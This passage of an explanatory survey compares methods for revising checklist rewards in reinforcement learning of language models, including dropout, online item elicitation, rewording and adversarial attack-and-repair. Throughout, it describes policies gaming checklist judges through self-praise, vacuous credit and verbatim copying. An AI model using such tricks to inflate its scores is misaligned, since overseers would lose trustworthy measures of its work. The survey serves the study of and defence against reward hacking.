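The late gains, calculated before rounding, are 2.0 points in medicine and 7.0 in science. Dropout reduced the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the reference score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points for the full list. The advantage lasted when the researchers extended training to two passes over the data, so dropout doesn't just delay the same fall by a few hundred steps. Block dropout added another 0.8 points in medicine and 1.5 in science.

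Removing too many checklist items can do harm. With about 60% of the medical items removed, the late score was 0.5 points lower than with the full list, probably because the remaining items covered too little of what makes an answer good.

The medical gain is also uncertain because nearly every result comes from a single training run. The exception is the 4-billion-parameter policy in medicine, which the researchers trained twice with half the items dropped. One run averaged 26.2 late in training, three points above the run with the full list, and the other averaged 23.1, about the same as the full list. Since two runs with the same setup differed by three points, a two-point gain could be chance. The seven-point gain in science is more convincing, and dropout also helped there at both smaller model sizes.

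Stopping early would have worked better than dropout in both fields. In science, the policy trained with the full list peaked at 67.5, ten points above the late average with dropout. But a developer can stop at the peak only by checking the policy with a reference judge, and this one costs 20 times as much per token as the training judge. Dropout is therefore most useful when the developer can't tell where the peak is.

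Random removal is also as likely to drop the decisive item as any other. On the four-item landlord list with equal weights, the blunt email and the friendly note tie at 0.75. If the request for the repair drops out, the note scores 1.0 and the blunt email 0.67. The researchers suggest that some items could be exempt from removal, but they didn't test this.

### Adding items as the policy changes

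Dropout can't add a requirement that nobody wrote down, so the checklist has to gain items during training, when the policy's own answers show what is missing. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) adds new items at every step.

For each prompt, the method pairs eight answers from the current policy with eight from a control model, which is either the model before training or the policy from the previous step. OpenAI's o3-mini compares the answers in each pair and writes new weighted items for differences that the existing checklist doesn't cover. Another prompt then removes duplicates, leaving about eight new items. The judge uses these along with the original items to score that step's answers.

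Rezaei and colleagues support the method with a bound on the error in each update. Let $g$ be the update that a perfect list would produce and $\hat g$ the update from the actual list. If $w_I$ holds the weights of the missing items and $\pi(y)$ is the policy's probability of an answer, then

$$\lVert g - \hat g\rVert \le \sqrt{\mathrm{E}\,\lVert\nabla\log\pi(y)\rVert^2}\;\lVert w_I\rVert_1.$$

The maximum possible error shrinks as the total weight of the missing items falls. But this bound assumes that the judge makes no mistakes and that every item on the checklist belongs there, so it doesn't limit the error from adding a bad item.

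One of the paper's examples shows how a bad item could arise. A user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the only checklist item requires the answer to mention limewater turning milky. One answer adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, which the paper presents as a strength that the checklist misses. But sulfur dioxide also turns limewater milky, so an item requiring this claim would reward a false statement.

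The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on prompts with human-written checklists and compared several ways of adding to those checklists. In the table, the GPQA scores come from policies trained on expert science and mathematics prompts, and the other scores come from policies trained on everyday prompts.

| Added to the human-written lists | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | Arena-Hard | GPQA |
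|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 | 34.7 |
| Nothing | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 | 36.2 |
| The same requirements for every prompt | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 | 36.6 |
| Items from single answers | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 | 33.6 |
| Items from pairs of answers | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 | 38.1 |

Comparing pairs of answers worked better than having o3-mini look at one answer at a time. It also mostly beat the fixed requirements from *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*. The 25-point gain in AlpacaEval win rate from training with online items is misleading, because only about two points remain after correcting for length. The Arena-Hard gain is better evidence. The GPQA lead over the human-written lists is about four questions.

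The original items stay on the list, which is the main safeguard against drift. The prompt also requires o3-mini to base each new item on something in one of the answers and to focus on what separates helpful answers from those "gaming the system". Some of the new items penalise excess, such as one against over-enumeration, and generated lists tend to lack items of this kind. But nothing checks whether a new item reflects what the user wants. The everyday prompts had about ten human-written items each, so eight new ones make up over 40% of the list.

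#### Keeping the items that separate answers

*DR Tulu* uses a similar method to train its research model, but grounds the items in web searches and removes old ones. Before training, GPT-4.1 reads search results for each question and writes a first set of items, which stays in use throughout. At each training step, it reads all the sampled answers, the searches behind them and the current list, then writes positive items for useful content that the list doesn't yet reward and negative items for bad habits. The negative items can catch a model copying retrieved text word for word so that every citation looks accurate.

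To stop the list from growing indefinitely, the method discards any added item on which all the answers get the same score. It ranks the remaining items by the standard deviation of the answers' scores and keeps only the top few.

Discarding an item on which all answers agree has no immediate effect on GRPO, but it carries the same risk as writing a list by comparing answers. Once every sampled email includes the repair request to the landlord, an added item about the request would be discarded. It would return only if GPT-4.1 detected that the policy had stopped including the request. The permanent items protect against this if the search results led GPT-4.1 to include the request among them.

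High variation can also mean that an item is easy to game or hard to judge. *Rubric Dropout* tested POW3R, which gives more weight to items on which the answers differ. POW3R's late medical score was 27.0, below the 28.2 for the unchanged list, and it had the most wrongly credited items of any medical run at that model size. This suggests that variation alone is a risky measure of an item's value, but it doesn't show that DR Tulu's rule fails, because the test was a single run of a modified POW3R and added no new items.

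Without the added items, DR Tulu's average score on three research benchmarks was up to 2 points lower, and the gap widened during training. The whole reinforcement learning stage raised its average on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6, so most of the improvement seems to come from other sources, including the searches used to write the permanent items. When the lists were kept fixed during training, search-based items led to an average of 56.7 after 500 steps, compared with 55.6 for items written without a search.

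The method also works when a weaker model writes and judges the items. When Qwen3-8B, the model DR Tulu was trained from, did both jobs, the policy gained 4.4 points in the first 1,000 steps, compared with 5.7 with the GPT models. But all the research benchmarks use checklists, so these results don't measure whether readers would prefer the reports.

### Rewording items without changing their meaning

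A list can also be complete but worded so loosely that the judge credits answers that don't do what an item requires. Fan and Yoon (2026) call this vacuous credit in *MetaRubric*. In their example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after receiving a stent and whether the schedule varies by region. One item requires the answer to ask where the patient lives. The policy's answer only mentions that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the item as met.

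Fan and Yoon tested how much judges rely on the content that a checklist item requires. They took 1,000 answers that had received credit for an item and had GPT-5.5 delete everything needed to meet it. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 instead deleted only generic statements, the judges still gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases, respectively. The required content evidently affected the judges' decisions, but much less than it should have.

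MetaRubric changes both the scoring and the checklist. The checklist stays fixed during each stage of training. The judge gives every item three scores between 0 and 1, for whether the answer satisfies the item, whether it contains the required content and whether the evidence supports it. The item's final score is the lowest of the three. Each prompt also has a second version in which one fact differs, such as the patient's age, with a checklist adapted to that fact.

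At the end of a stage, the method adjusts the weights. It groups items by importance and by how they change between the twin prompts, then measures how often the policy fails each group. If a group starts with weight $\omega$, its current weight is $\omega e^{\tau}$, and the update is

$$\tau \leftarrow \tau + \eta\,(L - \bar L),$$

where $L$ is the group's failure rate, $\bar L$ the average over all groups and η the step size. Groups that the policy fails more often than average gain weight. Limits on τ prevent an optional extra from ever outweighing an essential requirement.

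The method then has a model read the policy's recent answers and propose a clearer wording for an ambiguous item. For example, the model might change "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location", so that a remark about regional guidelines no longer satisfies the item.

MetaRubric has stricter safeguards against drift than the methods that add items. A new wording must make the judge agree more closely with a panel of reference judges on held-out answers, and a separate review must confirm that the item has kept its original meaning. But MetaRubric can't add missing items, so if the initial list left out the request for the heating repair, the revised list will too.

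On PubMedQA, which asks yes/no/maybe questions about medical research, MetaRubric scored 6.0 to 20.4 points higher than ordinary GRPO with a fixed checklist. Its lead over the best of three newer alternatives to GRPO, none of which revised the checklist, was only 0.2 to 1.8 points, and the 0.2-point lead, for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, amounts to one question out of 500.

Two further results on a 4-billion-parameter policy's accuracy in HealthBench-Hard make it hard to tell what the revisions contribute. The policy's accuracy score was 8.8 before training, 10.6 with ordinary GRPO and 13.0 with MetaRubric.

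- When the researchers froze both the wording and the weights but kept the other parts of the method, the score fell by 3.2 points, to below that of ordinary GRPO.
- When they trained a new policy on the final, fully revised list, it reached only 9.0, also below ordinary GRPO with the initial list.

Fan and Yoon conclude that the sequence of revisions matters more than the final list, because each revision targets the errors the policy is making at the time. This is plausible because wording that closes a loophole exploited late in training may not help a policy much before it has learned the basics. But each result comes from one training run, and the differences are small enough that some could be due to chance.

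### Errors among the best answers

Anyone using these methods has to decide which flaws are worth fixing. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chasing the Tail* that the errors that matter most are those among the highest-scoring answers.

They analyse a policy that maximises its checklist score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The best such policy multiplies the starting model's probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the checklist score and β is the strength of the penalty. Because this factor grows exponentially with the score, the highest-scoring answers come to dominate the policy's output.

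Suppose that the true quality of the starting model's answers is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The checklist scores have the same spread but may put the answers in the wrong order. If $g(u)$ is the true quality of answers that score $u$, the average quality after training is

$$\frac{\int_0^1 g(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)}.$$

With β = 0.1 and a perfect ranking, training raises average quality from 0.50 to 0.90. Average quality reaches only 0.60 if the checklist reverses the order of the better half of the answers, but still reaches 0.90, to two decimal places, if it reverses the order of the worse half. Confusing good emails with excellent ones therefore does far more harm here than confusing bad emails with terrible ones.

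In the model, all answers of equal quality get equal scores, so it leaves out tricks such as self-praise, which raise the scores of only some poor answers. But the exponential factor depends on the checklist score rather than on true quality, so a poor answer that gets a top score through such a trick would also become much more common. A checklist needs to be accurate for all high-scoring answers, including bad ones that look good.

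#### Contrasting strong answers

Zhang and colleagues apply the argument by refining each list before training. They collect answers from strong models, score them with the current list and take the top two. They then have GPT-4.1 identify how the two differ and add or sharpen items accordingly. They start the next round by rescoring all the answers with the new list.

In one medical case, two strong answers about a patient with serious symptoms tied on the initial checklist. GPT-4.1 then added an item requiring the answer to mention that urgent imaging is needed to confirm the diagnosis, and only one of the two answers met it.

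The table shows results from training Qwen3-8B-Base with different medical checklists. The win rate is against Qwen3-8B, as judged by GPT-4.1. The last column, from a separate test on general prompts, shows how often the checklists matched GPT-4.1's choice of the better of two strong answers.

| How the researchers refined the lists | HealthBench | Win rate (%) | Agreement on strong pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
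| No refinement | 0.300 | 21.7 | 40.3 |
| One pair from a weaker model | 0.291 | 22.4 | 42.2 |
| One pair from a strong model | 0.316 | 26.5 | 45.8 |
| Four pairs from a strong model | 0.335 | 31.4 | 49.2 |
| Four pairs from several strong models | 0.351 | 34.4 | 47.9 |

Stronger and more varied answers led to better policies, as Zhang and colleagues predicted. Their lists still agreed with GPT-4.1 on less than half of the strong pairs, partly because the test counted ties as errors. GPT-4.1 also wrote the lists, so the win rates and agreement figures may partly reflect how well a policy learned GPT-4.1's preferences. Zhang and colleagues chose this design to remove differences between the list's author and the judge. The HealthBench scores are better evidence because physicians wrote the test items.

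In longer training runs, policies trained with unrefined lists, or with lists refined on one pair, peaked early and then declined quickly. Policies trained with lists refined on four varied pairs also declined, but much later. This fits the method's main limit. The finished list doesn't change during training, so it can fix only faults that show up in answers from other models.

The refinements could also worsen the bias toward added content. The most common kind, 16.7% of the total, required an explicit statement or justification, while only 6.6% introduced penalties or prohibitions.

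### Attacking the list before training

Strong answers might not contain the tricks that a policy will discover, because the models that wrote them weren't trying to exploit the checklist. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have a model write answers specifically to exploit it.

RubricArmor starts with a checklist written from the instruction and repeats two steps, an attack and a repair. In the attack, a model writes an answer that should meet every item but still has a serious defect. The attack counts only if the judge gives the answer full marks and a separate quality judge confirms that the defect is real and substantially lowers the answer's quality. In the repair, another model revises the checklist. The system accepts the revision if the bad answer loses points and a reviewing model agrees that the other valid items remain intact. The process runs for at most seven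 rounds and stops sooner after three rounds in a row without an accepted revision.

The friendly note would be an ideal attack on the original landlord checklist, and the revision would add an item requiring the missing repair request. A later attack might ask for the repair but threaten the landlord with an invented lease clause, which could lead to an item against false claims. The system stores earlier attacks so that a new revision is less likely to undo an old one.

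Yang and colleagues tested RubricArmor's checklists on nine sets of answer pairs with known preferences. The checklists favored the right answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for lists made with the method from *Chasing the Tail* and 70.1% for lists written directly from the instruction. Accuracy was lower when the system wrote trial answers without trying to exploit the list (72.8%) or looked for exploits without writing out the answers (71.7%), so both parts seem necessary. The researchers also report that training with RubricArmor's checklists produced the best policy in 13 of 15 settings.

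The system has no built-in test of whether good answers still pass after a repair. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for the capital of France, and the attack response names Paris but places it in Asia. A repair that required answers to name the right continent would catch the error but would also penalize the correct reply "Paris". The system relies on the reviewing model alone to reject such items.

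In the main experiments, one model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, attacked the list, confirmed the defects, wrote the repairs and reviewed them. A defect it can't detect will survive every round. The policy also searches far more widely than seven attacks per prompt can, and it adapts to the training judge's weaknesses. Some tricks, such as self-praise in CHERRL, appear only late in training.

### Failures and costs compared

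| Method | Failure it addresses | Main added cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric Dropout | Tricks that reliably satisfy particular items | None, or one grouping of items before training |
| Online Rubrics Elicitation | Requirements that come to light during training | Eight comparisons per prompt at every step, and more items to judge |
| DR Tulu | Missing facts and new bad habits | Web searches, and a model call per prompt at every step |
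| MetaRubric | Loose wording and credit for absent content | Three scores per item, twin prompts and a panel of reference judges |
| Chasing the Tail | Ties and wrong rankings among strong answers | Answers from strong models and several revisions per list, before training |
| RubricArmor | Gaps that an attacker can find in advance | Up to seven rounds of attack and repair per list, before training |

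Adding items during training takes more work the longer training runs. Rezaei and colleagues went through 1,500 everyday prompts three times, which required 36,000 comparisons, not counting the work of removing duplicates or judging the new items. RubricArmor would need at most 10,500 rounds for the same prompts, although each round takes several model calls. Its finished checklists could then be used to train any number of policies.

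The gains can't be ranked because the experiments used different policies, judges and benchmarks. *Rubric Armor* compares its lists with those from *Chasing the Tail*, but none of the papers compares dropout with adding items. The two could be combined, since dropout works with any list and adds no judging, but the training judge would stay the same. MetaRubric is the only one of the six that changes how the judge awards credit. Mahmoud and colleagues' runs suggest this matters, since a stronger training judge greatly reduced exploitation of the same fixed lists.
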